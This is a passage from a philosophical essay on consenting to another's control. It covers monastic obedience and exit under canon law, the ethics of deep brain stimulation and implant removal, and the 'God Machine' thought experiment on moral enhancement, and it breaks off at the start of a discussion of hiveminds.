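Suppose Martin wants to leave at fifty. He needs an indult, a formal permission, and is supposed to ask for one only for the gravest reasons. The head of his order forwards the request, with an opinion, to the Vatican or in some cases to a bishop. If the indult is granted, his vows end unless he refuses it when he is notified. He can also ask to live outside the community for up to five years while keeping his vows.

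Martin made his promise to God, not to the abbot, but the Church claims the power to dispense him from it. Without a dispensation, a believer might feel bound by his promise even if nobody tried to keep him in the monastery.

He could also just walk out. Under canon law, his superiors must look for him and help him return, but if he stays away for twelve months, they must treat him as dismissed, and his vows end once the Church authorities confirm it. Stubborn disobedience in a serious matter can also lead to dismissal, after two warnings and a chance to defend himself. A monastery's last resort is to send the monk away, rather than bring him back as a slave owner would a runaway. This depends partly on the state, since in medieval England a superior could ask the king's officers to arrest a runaway monk and return him.

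Leaving is hard in practice. In the strictest orders, Martin would have given away all his property and lost the capacity to own any. After twenty-three years of perpetual vows, he can't claim anything for his work, though the canons require the order to treat him with equity and charity. He can leave, which Ruth's paper doesn't allow her to do, but he may have no savings, no pension and no recent experience of paying rent.

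### Can an autonomous person accept a duty to obey?

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that authority always conflicts with our duty to be morally autonomous. His argument depends on defining obedience as doing what someone tells you to do "because he tells you to do it", a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). If Martin works in the laundry because the abbot said so, rather than because he has concluded that he should, he has handed over a decision that he had a duty to make. On this view, his vow is a promise to neglect that duty.

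Aquinas had answered a similar objection by saying that a person uses his own counsel in obeying, as in everything else. Wolff could accept this. Martin may decide for himself every morning to obey without deciding whether that day's order is right.

Joseph Raz gave the best-known reply. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as whether anything can justify subjecting one's will to another's. He thinks something can, and his normal justification thesis states the usual justification. As Darwall (2011) puts it in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, one person's claim to authority over a second is justified if the second would better comply with the reasons that already apply to him by treating the first person's directives as authoritative.

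Raz also claims that an authoritative order replaces those reasons in the subject's deliberation. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's remark that the decision isn't "just another reason to be added to the others".

Suppose Martin likes to fast, and ten times a year he has to choose between fasting and eating normally. The right choice depends on his health, his prayers, and whether he has to teach the next day. He and the abbot agree on six of the ten occasions and are right on five of them. They disagree on the other four, and the abbot is right on three of those. Martin gets six right by deciding for himself and eight by obeying, so the abbot passes Raz's test on fasting.

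Martin might prefer to compromise by treating the order as one weighty reason and overriding it when he feels sure. Suppose he feels sure in two of the four disagreements, and that feeling sure is unrelated to being right. On average he gets seven right, which is worse than if he always obeyed. The abbot has already considered Martin's health and teaching, so when Martin weighs them again he mostly brings back his own mistakes.

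An order needn't exclude every reason a person has for disobeying it. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction may exclude an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but she may still consider that the work is dangerous or immoral. Martin could likewise stop weighing his wish to fast against the abbot's order and still refuse an order to starve himself.

Darwall thinks Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. The monastery's nurse may know more about fasting than the abbot, so that Martin would do best by following her instructions, but that doesn't give her a right to command him or to hold him to account if he ignores her. Martin's vow can give the abbot this right, because consent, like a promise, can give someone the power to impose duties. The vow explains why Martin owes obedience to the abbot in particular, while Raz's test is about whether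 he does better by obeying.

Martin may find it hard to know that the abbot passes. He has no list of the ten right answers, so he has to estimate the abbot's record using the judgement he is supposed to distrust. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate.

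Raz also supports much less obedience than Ignatius wanted. A superior who lacks prudence will often fail Raz's test, but Ignatius says to obey him anyway because God will supply what is missing. If God does, obeying may still be the best way to follow reason, but someone who doesn't believe this has no such ground for obeying an imprudent superior.

Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that even if Raz's account succeeds, the tension with autonomy remains, because one aspect of our autonomy gives way to another. This seems true of Martin, who lives more consistently by his own values when the abbot decides about fasting, but no longer makes that decision himself. Wolff is right that Martin gives something up, but it doesn't follow that he is wrong to do so.

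### Is Martin's life autonomous?

Even if Martin has good reason to obey, he may lack autonomy while he obeys. Oshana would say he lacks it, however happy he is, because the abbot decides whether he teaches or washes sheets and whether he may live elsewhere.

The limits on the abbot should matter on her account. He has to govern by the order's rules, and Martin can appeal to a higher authority. Most superiors serve for a fixed term, although an order's constitutions can exempt its head. These limits make arbitrary interference less likely than it would be under a slave owner, but they don't give Martin control of his career.

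The philosopher Andrea Westlund disagrees with Oshana. She thinks a person can defer and still be autonomous, as long as she holds herself answerable for the commitments she acts on. She must be ready to respond when other people challenge those commitments, though her answers don't have to persuade anyone. The Deferential Wife does not meet this condition if she can only repeat her husband's views whenever someone asks why she defers.

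Suppose Martin's sister visits and asks why he let the abbot take him out of the school, where he was good at his job. He says that he had started to teach for the applause, and that a community can't function if everyone picks his own work. She replies that the abbot may simply dislike him. He thinks about it, admits it is possible, and explains why he would still rather obey than start judging each order by its motive. Westlund would count him as autonomous, but not if he could only answer that the abbot had spoken and treated his sister's questions as a temptation.

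Ignatius's practice of raising difficulties helps keep a monk answerable in this way, but his advice to look only for reasons on the superior's side makes this harder. A Jesuit who follows that advice may become fluent in defending the orders he is given without ever being open to the thought that one is wrong.

Both philosophers seem to describe something real about Martin, who has little control over his circumstances and a good deal of responsibility for his way of life. But Westlund's condition offers him little protection, because a thoughtful, articulate monk can still have a terrible abbot. For protection, he needs what Oshana cares about, such as limits on the abbot's power and a way to leave.

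### When the superior is the danger

Some of the safeguards address this problem. Under canon law, superiors may not press members to reveal their consciences, and they may hear a member's confession only if the member asks. Inspectors visit the houses at set times. Members must answer the inspectors' questions truthfully, and nobody may stop them from doing so.

The history of the Legion of Christ, an order of priests founded in Mexico in 1941, shows how such protections can fail. Its founder, Marcial Maciel, led it until 2005. Besides the usual vows, members took a private vow never to criticise their superiors and to report anyone who did. In 1997, former members publicly accused Maciel of sexually abusing them when they were boys or young men in the order. Some said they had lied to Vatican investigators in the 1950s to protect him. The Vatican disciplined him only in 2006. In 2010, after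 an inspection by five bishops, it stated that there was incontrovertible testimony against him and that he had discredited people who questioned his conduct. In its own 2019 report, the Legion counted at least 60 minors among his victims.

By the standards of both Aquinas and Ignatius, nobody owed Maciel obedience in this. But some accusers said he had told them that the pope permitted what he was doing. A boy who has learned to treat his superior's orders as God's will would struggle to recognize that claim as false. The inspections depended on members being willing to speak against the founder, but he had trained them to regard criticism as a sin. Pope Benedict XVI later abolished the private vow.

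We can't judge how common such abuse is from one order under a predatory founder, but the case isn't unique. Pope Francis acknowledged in 2019 that priests and bishops had sexually abused nuns.

The right to leave was also less useful to these boys than it would be to Martin. Many had entered very young, far from their families, and had no adult life to go back to. Martin entered at twenty-three and has a sister who visits and asks uncomfortable questions.

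The Church is still changing who can check a superior's power. In some self-governing monasteries, the local bishop used to decide whether to dismiss a member, but the superior now decides, with the consent of her council. A member has thirty days to appeal, and the appeal suspends the dismissal. Giving the superior this power made it difficult to dismiss the superior herself. In March 2026, Pope Leo XIV allowed the Vatican to authorise the bishop to do so.

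## Patients whose decisions depend on a brain implant

Martin can obey the abbot and still think clearly about whether to stay. Some patients with brain implants can't be sure of doing the same, because the treatment they chose affects the judgement they would need to reconsider it. Others came to rely on an implant for everyday decisions and then lost it.

### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

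In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator near the collarbone. It can restore control of movement in advanced Parkinson's disease, and doctors can adjust it or switch it off without another operation.

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutchman whose brain stimulation made him manic after three years. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors changed the settings, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but he could no longer get out of bed. They found no setting that avoided both problems. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) explains that the range of settings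 that could do this had shrunk as his disease progressed, so he faced a choice that he hadn't faced when the treatment began.

The patient could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off and a clear mind, or on a chronic psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move about and do most things for himself. His doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

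If they had asked him with the device on, he might well have given the same answer, but it would have shown only what he wanted while manic. With the device off, the current wasn't causing his preference, and he could compare the two lives from experience. He therefore knew much more about what he was agreeing to than Ruth does.

Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, considers whether a man who can't leave his bed is too desperate to choose well, and finds no obvious sign that the patient's emotions were impaired. Even mild depression wouldn't by itself have made him incompetent. This seems right, since patients in great distress consent to operations every day, and the distress is often a good reason to consent. Other people would have chosen differently. Glannon mentions Sigmund Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for years and refused anything stronger than aspirin until near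 the end because he wanted to think clearly.

The Dutch patient kept his agency, and could carry out more of his intentions on the ward than in bed, but he gave up his competence and with it the ability to change his mind about the treatment. Glannon points out that this differs from an advance directive for dementia, in which a person plans for a gradual and irreversible decline. This patient would become incompetent as soon as the stimulator came on, and competent again if someone turned it off. He didn't want the mania, but accepted it so that he could move.

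### Whether to ask him again

Because the mania was reversible, Glannon thinks the doctors had to offer to switch the device off later and discuss the choice again. Without that offer, the man may have given up his judgement for good, rather than for a period.

The offer would be awkward to carry out. Once he is manic, he isn't competent to decide and may refuse to let anyone touch the stimulator. He would have to agree beforehand that the doctors may turn it off over his objections, a kind of self-binding directive. He would also always answer from his bed, with the misery of being unable to move fresh in his mind. He couldn't give a competent opinion while living the life he had chosen, so the doctors would have to tell him what he had been like on the ward and hope he remembered some of it.

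Glannon adds that if the patient competently refuses any future reassessment, the doctors must respect that too. This is harder to accept, because it would give him something like the last clause of Ruth's paper. There is a case for respecting the refusal, since every reassessment takes away the relief he chose, and he could reasonably ask for reassessments to be rare. But his refusal today is poor evidence of what he would want after two years on a psychiatric ward, and a day in bed once a year seems a small burden if it shows whether he still wants the same thing.

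The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests instead that he may have chosen stimulation because he felt more authentically himself with it on. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that this is speculation without testimony from the patient. We have little evidence of why he chose stimulation, and none of whether he was later glad he did.

His case is also extreme. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* estimates that 4 percent of patients with electrodes in this part of the brain develop hypomania, and doctors can sometimes stop it by adjusting the stimulator. A systematic review, *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, concludes that the psychiatric effects remain poorly understood. The Dutch case shows that stimulation can force such a choice on someone, but not how often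 this happens, and doctors are more likely to write up a dilemma than a patient who did well.

### An implant that gives warnings

Other implants give the patient information without altering her judgement. In an Australian trial, the first of its kind in humans, surgeons implanted a device in fifteen people whose epilepsy hadn't responded to treatment. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, an algorithm learned each patient's own patterns, and a hand-held unit used lights or sounds to warn of a likely seizure. The patient could then take medication or get somewhere safe.

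Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017). They spoke to five in person, for about an hour on average, and corresponded with the sixth by email. They asked open-ended questions about life with epilepsy and with the device, then grouped the answers by theme.

Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. Patient 1 could "push on" with things he wanted to do, such as playing cricket. Patient 6 could bake, bathe and shower safely, slept better, and thought she made better decisions. She compared the device to a teddy bear that was always there at night. Eventually she regarded it as part of her, and said, "With this device I found myself."

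Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before. Patient 3 had had seizures since she was sixteen but had never really thought of herself as an epileptic. The device was always beeping and red, and she felt sick all the time, different from everyone else, and unable to control what she was going to do. She became depressed, as she had been before the trial.

The device never made a decision for Patient 3, so her case shows that someone can lose her sense of control without anyone taking her choices away. Patient 6, by contrast, said that nothing could stop her, and Gilbert and colleagues warn that a patient may feel more capable than she is. A feeling of control is some evidence of autonomy, but we would also need to know how good the device's warnings were and how the patient used them.

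Six volunteers from one experimental trial are not enough to show what proportion of users would react like Patient 3. The researchers acknowledge this and say they can't isolate the cause of the changes. They still suggest that doctors may decline to implant such devices in people who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image. One patient's experience seems weak support for that suggestion. Doctors would respect candidates' choice more by warning them about her experience and giving them an easy way to silence the device.

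### When the company fails

Rita Leggett was Patient 14 of the fifteen. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she had epilepsy from birth and had the operation at forty-nine. Her account is so close to Patient 6's in the interviews that they may be the same woman, so we shouldn't count them as two independent cases.

NeuroVista, the Seattle company behind the device, spent $70 million and then couldn't find enough new investors. Leggett kept her implant as long as the researchers could manage, and was the last person in the trial to give it up. But the company would no longer be there to help if a lead broke, the battery ran out or the wound became infected.

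After the removal she had seizures again. According to the Star-Telegram, she told researchers that she always felt "like there was something missing". When she has a funny feeling now, she often can't tell whether a seizure is coming, and sometimes asks her husband whether to take a pill.

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, interviewed her over six years. They argue that the company had created a new person, and that removing the device ended that person. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because the woman who mourned the device must have been the same woman who had lived with it. She had lost abilities and a confidence that she had built her life around, and that loss is serious even if no person ceased to exist.

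According to the extended mind thesis, things outside the brain can be part of a person's mind if she relies on them in the right way. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* suggests that if an implant is part of someone's mind, her right to mental integrity could protect it. Leggett trusted her implant and used it constantly, so it is a good candidate. But her claim to keep it doesn't obviously depend on whether it was part of her mind. A woman who relies on a wheelchair suffers a grave loss if someone takes it away, whether or not it is part of her body.

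### Did she agree to lose it?

People who join such trials may sign a form agreeing that surgeons will remove the implant when the study ends. Zhao and Lin (2026) argue in *Consent in flux* that a participant's consent to removal can be valid when she signs but can lose its authority after she has lived with the device and come to depend on it, because nobody can know beforehand what it will be like to have the device and then lose it.

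Zhao and Lin acknowledge that many things in life are like that, including childbirth and serious illness. They say implants are special because the device may become part of how the person acts, which changes what she would lose if it were removed. A simpler argument supports much the same conclusion. Removal is surgery, and a competent patient can refuse surgery even if she agreed to it last year.

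That right wouldn't have helped Leggett much. She could have refused the operation and kept a device that nobody would repair. To go on living as she had, she needed someone to maintain it, and a right to refuse surgery doesn't oblige anyone to do that. Zhao and Lin want participants to be able to leave a study, keep the implant and still receive support. They also want periodic meetings to renew consent and continuing ethical review. But if the maker is bankrupt, the support has to come from somewhere else, such as a fund the maker paid into before the first operation.

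The problem has become more pressing since March 2026, when China approved an invasive implant that helps paralysed people regain hand function. Zhao and Lin describe it as the first such device in the world to reach routine clinical use. They note that Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing invasive implants, and worry that hospitals will treat removal as the default unless there is a similar arrangement for keeping them.

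### Consent to advice, automatic treatment and changed motives

A patient whose implant only gives advice needs to consent to the surgery, to the collection of her brain data, and to hearing what the device reports, which Patient 3 found unbearable. She should also know what will happen if the trial ends or the company closes. She doesn't have to consent in advance to a particular response to each warning, because she decides how to respond when the warning comes.

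If the seizure device gave the drug itself, Richter explains, the patient would no longer consent to each dose, so she would have to agree beforehand to a rule for giving them. She would need to know what triggers a dose, how often the device is wrong, and who can change the settings. Richter thinks the patient should be able to turn the device off at any time, but accepts that it may have to act by itself when a seizure is coming too fast for her to decide. A pacemaker already works in roughly this way, and few people feel that it controls them.

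This kind of consent is easier to give to a device that controls heartbeat than to one that controls mood. Goering, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Staying in the Loop*, worry that self-adjusting stimulation for psychiatric illness may take away people's control over things they normally expect to govern themselves. Doctors have already treated one woman, depressed since childhood, with an implant that stimulates her brain when it detects activity linked to her symptoms. Richter discusses an imaginary patient called Cora, who has a similar device and goes to a funeral. The device can detect that she is sad but has no information about the funeral, so it may lift her mood when she has good reason to grieve.

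Cora could approve each stimulation beforehand, but that would be impractical if the device acted many times a day. An off switch is more practical, but it protects her only if she is willing to use it. If the stimulation makes her content, it may also remove her wish to question it. The Dutch patient had a more severe form of the same problem.

So consent to a device that changes motivation has to include a way to check the decision that doesn't depend on the changed motivation. The Dutchman's doctors could turn the stimulator off and ask him. This may be harder with Cora, because depression can return sharply when stimulation stops, and her answer might then reflect the illness. Since she may have no neutral state in which to decide, her doctors would do better to agree with her beforehand on what would count as the treatment going wrong, and to give someone she trusts a say in judging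 whether it has.

*What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* goes further, arguing that outside medicine people shouldn't be free to sign away their mental integrity at all, because some implants may be impossible to remove or switch off. This argument resembles the objection to irrevocable servitude, and it is strongest when the decision can't be reversed. It gives much less reason to forbid an implant that a healthy person can try for a month and then have switched off, provided someone checks on her while it is on.

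### When software finishes the sentence

Some implants use AI to work out what a paralysed person is trying to say or do. Richter thinks this is acceptable as long as it preserves or increases the patient's autonomy. Software that helps a man with motor neurone disease select letters lets him communicate again, and he still chooses what to say. Delegation becomes a problem when the system chooses or reorders his goals in ways he can't understand or interrupt.

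Users seem to regard such actions as their own. Zhao and Lin describe interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine users of brain-computer interfaces. One went from saying that she moved the robotic arm to saying "I moved my arm". Another got angry with himself when the system issued a wrong command, because he assumed he hadn't concentrated.

Nine interviews are a small sample, and a person's sense of authorship can be mistaken. Participants in the Lund experiment explained why they had chosen faces that they had not in fact chosen. Suppose a paralysed woman begins a message to her brother with "I'm tired", meaning to say that she is tired of the treatment. The software, which has learned from her earlier messages, finishes it with "so let's talk tomorrow". Because the sentence is polite and sounds like her, she may let it stand, or even come to think that it was what she meant.

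The more text the software supplies, the harder it is to tell whether it is helping a patient say something or determining what she says. She could ask to approve each sentence before the device speaks it, though this would slow the conversation. When chatting with her brother, she might skip that step and accept the risk that the software will put words in her mouth. But if her doctor asks whether she wants to continue the treatment, he should turn the completion off and wait while she spells out her answer.

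## A computer that blocks wrong choices: the God Machine thought experiment

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012) imagined a computer that would change what people decide. They were defending moral enhancement, which means making people morally better, for example with drugs that increase their sympathy for others. Critics had objected that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong, so Savulescu and Persson described a machine that would take away that freedom and asked what would be so bad about losing it.

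### What the machine does

The story takes place in 2050, when scientists can modify the neurons of human embryos so that a computer, the God Machine, can read and control them. The machine monitors everyone's thoughts, desires and intentions, and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. Vagena (2018) translated the story into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*.

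The God Machine does not prevent small lies or infidelities. But if a man forms the intention to murder someone and will inevitably act on it, the machine changes his mind. He feels revulsion at killing an innocent person and attributes it to his moral education.

People know that the machine exists but not how often it intervenes. Some who prize complete freedom take extra courses and therapy to rid themselves of evil intentions, so that the machine never has to intervene. People once disagreed about whether it should also prevent adultery or cheating in exams. The machine settled the matter by blocking only acts that would have sent someone to prison, and the prisons closed.

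### Joining it and being made to join

Nobody in the story seems to have asked for the machine. But Savulescu and Persson also discuss people who connect to it voluntarily, and they think the machine might then leave these people's autonomy intact even when it intervenes. They compare them to Odysseus, whose crew respected his autonomy by keeping him tied up.

The comparison with Odysseus is only partly convincing. He knew which temptation was coming and roughly how long it would last, and he could feel the ropes. Someone who joins the God Machine can't feel it working. After ten years they may not know whether it has ever changed their mind, so they can't judge whether they were right to join.

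Savulescu and Persson would also allow society to connect children, since we would physically restrain a child who was about to kill someone. The children could decide as adults whether to stay connected. The hardest case is an adult whom the state connects against his will. Savulescu and Persson accept that the machine would undermine his autonomy and subject him to an alien will, but they think preventing harm to others could justify this. They cite Mill's principle that society may use power over someone against his will for that purpose.

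Savulescu and Persson defend voluntary connection on the grounds of the joiner's autonomy, and compulsory connection on the grounds of everyone else's safety. These defences conflict over the right to disconnect. Someone who joined to control himself has a good claim to that right, but if everyone has it, the people most likely to commit murder can leave. Savulescu and Persson admit that criminals probably wouldn't volunteer, and that ending serious crime would mean connecting some people by force.

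### The freedom to fall

The God Machine thought experiment was a reply to an objection from the British philosopher John Harris. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made mankind "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, takes this to mean that even God couldn't have made falling impossible and still left us free. Harris argues that a person may know what is good, but doing it is a choice only if she could have done something else. "There is no virtue in doing what you must," he writes. He prefers methods that give people reasons to behave well, such as teaching children to imagine being on the receiving end of what they do.

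It isn't clear whether Harris means the freedom to choose to do wrong or the freedom to act on that choice. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, explains the difference with the novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which a treatment makes a violent young man, Alex, sick whenever he tries to hurt someone. Alex can still choose violence but can't carry it out. If the treatment had changed his feelings so that he never decided to be violent, it would have taken away the choice as well. The God Machine could block only the act or the choice too, depending on whether it intervenes just after a murderer decides to kill or just before.

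Pugh suggests that Harris values the two freedoms together, because a choice that can't affect the world hardly matters. If the machine guarantees that nobody will be murdered, your neighbour won't be murdered whatever you decide. Pugh connects this with Aristotle's view that a good life consists in exercising virtue, not merely possessing it.

This is the most interesting version of the objection, but Pugh gives two reasons to doubt it. First, if your neighbour is alive because of your decision and not the machine's, that may be enough to make you responsible for sparing him. Second, if the freedom to fall matters because people need it to flourish, it also matters that murder and assault stop their victims from flourishing.

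### An intervener that never acts

In their main reply to Harris, Savulescu and Persson borrow from Harry Frankfurt, whose account of desires about desires came up in Ruth's case. In 1969 Frankfurt attacked the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise.

Suppose Helen stands to inherit her uncle's house and briefly considers pushing him down the stairs. She decides not to, because she is fond of him and it would be wrong. She doesn't know that a device in her brain would have stopped her if she had been about to decide to kill him. The device never had to act. Helen couldn't have decided to kill him, but she spared him for the same reasons she would have had without the device. She seems to deserve as much credit as someone with no device, because credit depends on how she actually reached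 her decision, and the device played no part in that.

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, used a case of this kind against Harris's book *How to be Good*. Harris had replied that Helen is like a man who isn't free to leave a room because it is locked, though he doesn't know it. They answered that if the man stays because he wants to, he stays freely. Suppose he could get up and check the door but doesn't bother. They think it would be peculiar if whether he stays freely depended on whether he would have found it locked.

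Later that year Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, cited John Locke, who first described the locked room. Locke thought the man inside stays voluntarily but isn't at liberty to leave. In one of Harris's own examples, the authorities secretly cancel your passport, but you never try to travel. In another, a seriously ill woman hoards painkillers in case she wants to end her life, and the machine swaps them for sugar pills. She dies naturally without finding out. Harris thinks both people have lost something.

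He is right about that, but it doesn't refute Frankfurt. Helen can deserve full credit for her decision and still lack an option that other people have. Harris's examples show that losing an option can be bad for someone who never uses it, but he picked options worth having. A passport is valuable even if its owner never uses it, but it is much harder to say what Helen loses if she can't murder her uncle.

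Now suppose that Helen does decide to push her uncle, and the device changes her mind. Frankfurt's argument no longer helps, because it depends on how she actually reached her decision, and the device is now part of that process. She deserves no credit for sparing him, and she hasn't governed herself. She may sincerely endorse her new intention, but that doesn't show self-government, since the hypnotist's victim who passed Frankfurt's test of autonomy did the same.

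The God Machine's secrecy makes things worse because it also affects innocent people. A woman who overcomes a murderous impulse by herself can't tell whether she or the machine stopped it, so she can't know that she deserves the credit.

### Is the loss worth it?

Persson and Savulescu accept that their device "deprives you of your freedom – and even ability" to do wrong. They also say it isn't moral enhancement in their sense, because it doesn't strengthen anyone's motivation to do what is right. Harris presented this as a retreat. He was wrong about the God Machine, because the 2012 paper already said it wasn't moral enhancement. He had a better case about their 2008 article, which called for moral enhancement on a scale that would *ensure* nobody used weapons of mass destruction and said there were strong reasons to make it compulsory. Stronger motives can make a massacre less likely,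 but they can't ensure that nobody commits one.

Persson and Savulescu still think the machine could be justified. Harris objected that it would stop people learning from their moral mistakes. They replied that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that whatever anyone learns by torturing a child isn't worth the harm. The review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* shows that other writers disagree about giving up freedom for good behaviour. David DeGrazia warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, while another critic doubts that moral perfection is worth the loss of autonomy.

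The philosopher John Danaher argues that moral freedom makes good deeds better and bad deeds worse. A gift is better when the giver could have kept the money, and a killing is worse when the killer acted freely than when he was sleepwalking. If so, freedom has no fixed value that we must always preserve, and preventing a free murder doesn't destroy anything good. But the machine would still do damage if it acted too early. A man who is about to master his own temper is doing something good, and his freedom makes it better, so the machine should wait until it is certain that he will fail. The machine in the story does wait, but a real one would sometimes make wrong predictions.

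Pugh poses a dilemma for people who object to compulsory moral enhancement because it violates freedom. Prison officials once painted holding cells a shade of pink that studies had linked to less violence. If we accept this, he argues, we need a reason to treat a drug or an implant with similar effects differently. If critics say that both interfere with freedom only slightly, then preventing serious harm will probably outweigh the interference. If they say that this freedom must never be violated, then they must also object to the pink paint.

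The dilemma is a problem for Harris because he treats the loss of freedom as decisive. It does less to defend the God Machine, because the machine differs from paint in more than its effects on behaviour. A prisoner can see the paint, and the paint can't pick out one intention and replace it with another or be used to change his religion.

### The kindly master

The machine could be used for something else, which leads to a different objection. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a slave whose master could block any of his plans but is kind and lets him do as he likes. Most of us feel that this man isn't free, although nobody interferes with him. On Pettit's republican account, he is unfree because he lives under domination.

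Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, applies this to the God Machine. The machine changes only murderous intentions, but the same techniques could change any others. Everyone under it can therefore act only as it permits, including Helen when she spares her uncle without its intervention. Sparrow concludes that the machine takes away people's freedom altogether by taking away their freedom to fall.

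"Altogether" seems too strong, since the citizens still choose their work and whom to marry for their own reasons. But the objection doesn't depend on that word, and Frankfurt's case doesn't answer it. Frankfurt shows that Helen can be responsible for a decision that an idle device would have blocked, but Pettit's slave is also responsible for his decisions, and that doesn't make him free.

Harris compared the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu call this an exaggeration, because the machine restricts very little and people who live under decent laws aren't slaves. This reply would work if slavery were only a matter of how often someone interferes. Persson and Savulescu also point out that billions of people are comfortable with the idea of a God who can read every mind and block any decision. Believers can say that God is perfectly good and will never abuse this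 power, but the master in Pettit's example was also kind. Anyone who raises the domination objection must either accept that such a God would dominate us or explain why perfect goodness makes a difference that ordinary kindness doesn't.

The practical worry with a machine is whether anyone can rely on it to behave well. If it chose its own list of forbidden acts, it could choose a different one. Harris imagines it reasoning that people fall into temptation through their eyes, and arranging for all future children to be born blind.

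### Consent, exit and a fixed list

Consent alone doesn't remove domination, because a man who freely agrees to have a master still has one, though he may have less to complain about. Sparrow makes an exception for people who modify themselves. He says this is at worst the tyranny of an earlier self over a later one, and that people have a right to it within limits. His example is an Odysseus who gets too drunk to reach the helm when he hears the Sirens. But getting drunk doesn't give anyone else control over Odysseus, whereas someone who connects to the God Machine binds himself and also gives power to whoever runs it.

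A right to disconnect does more, because a servant who can leave is much less at his master's mercy. But this machine could alter a member's wish to leave. He might wake up determined to disconnect, then change his mind without suspecting that the machine was responsible. As with the Dutch patient's brain stimulator, someone would have to switch the connection off from time to time and ask him again whether he wants it.

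Persson and Savulescu suggest a version of the fixed list in which an elected assembly would review borderline acts, but killing and torturing innocent people would always be forbidden, and some other acts would always be allowed. If members of the assembly were about to change these permanent entries, the machine would change their minds. This would protect citizens from a bad assembly, but nobody could correct a mistake in the permanent lists, and citizens would depend on the machine to keep to them.

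A limit on what the machine can do would be safer than a rule about what it may do. If the device could only stop a man's arm as he swung it at someone, and couldn't access his beliefs or plans, it would be more like a locked door than a master. It would also be much less powerful than the machine in the story, since it couldn't stop him from ordering a murder by telephone.

### Gareth joins for a year

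Suppose Gareth has twice put another man in hospital. He is ashamed of it and joins a voluntary version of the God Machine for a year. The machine is allowed to block only serious assaults.

In March a stranger insults him in a pub, and he walks out. The machine does not intervene, so he deserves the credit for leaving. In June he discovers that his business partner has emptied their account. He drives towards the partner's house, rings the company that runs the machine, and demands that it disconnect him at once.

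If the company agrees, the machine won't stop him on the sort of evening he joined for. He may well be competent, since angry people usually understand what they are doing, and courts hold them responsible for it. In that respect he seems to be like Clara early in an episode, when compulsion was hard to justify, but he has less to lose. Clara would lose her liberty and have to take drugs, whereas Gareth would lose only the ability to commit a serious assault, which he had no right to do anyway, and the machine would read his mind for a little longer. A three-day delay, which he agreed to when he joined, seems reasonable for the sake of his partner's safety.

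During those days the machine must not alter his wish to disconnect. If it calmed him down about that too, the company could truthfully report that he had withdrawn his request, and nobody would know what he would have wanted without the machine's interference.

As he turns into his partner's street, the machine changes his mind and he decides to call a lawyer. He deserves some credit for having joined, but none for that decision. The company should tell him the next day what happened. Otherwise he would think he had mastered his temper, and so might leave at the end of the year.

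A milder intervention might have been better for Gareth. Douglas (2013) argues in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that an intervention needn't restrict the freedom to be immoral if it only weakens someone's temptation to act against his own sincere judgement. A drug that reduced Gareth's rage would let him decide about the lawyer himself, but it might not have been enough that night.

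Three days later, someone who doesn't work for the company asks Gareth again. He may say he is glad they waited. But suppose he calmly says that he can't bear having had a thought put into his head and wants to leave. The company should then disconnect him, even though six months of his year remain, because he joined to be protected from his rage and he isn't in a rage now.

His partner may be alarmed to hear it. If Gareth is calm and still plans to attack him, the state has the same reason to stop Gareth as it would if he had never joined. A court would need evidence that Gareth was dangerous, and his agreement to a year of the machine wouldn't count as permission to keep him on it.

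## Joining a group mind

Gareth remains a separate person throughout, even on the night the God Machine changes his mind, but people who merged their minds with others might not. Danaher and Petersen argue in their 2020 paper, *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, that merging could still be good.

Danaher and Petersen begin with the Borg, the villains in *Star Trek* who absorb other species into a single collective by force. They then imagine a more polite collective that comes to Earth and lets each person choose whether to merge. The story represents a choice that they expect technology to give people sooner or later.

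### What counts as a hivemind

Danaher and Petersen use "hivemind" in two senses. In the broad sense, a hivemind exists whenever individual agents together form another agent of some moral significance. A close couple or a good team can qualify, so most of us already belong to several. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective, so that they no longer have moral value of their own and nobody could recover them as separate people. The difference is one of degree, but they mostly discuss the narrow kind because it is more extreme.

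They also distinguish two ways minds can unite. A group has rational unity to the extent that its members share beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation, so that it reasons as one agent. It has phenomenological unity to the extent that its members share experiences, such as seeing or feeling the same thing.

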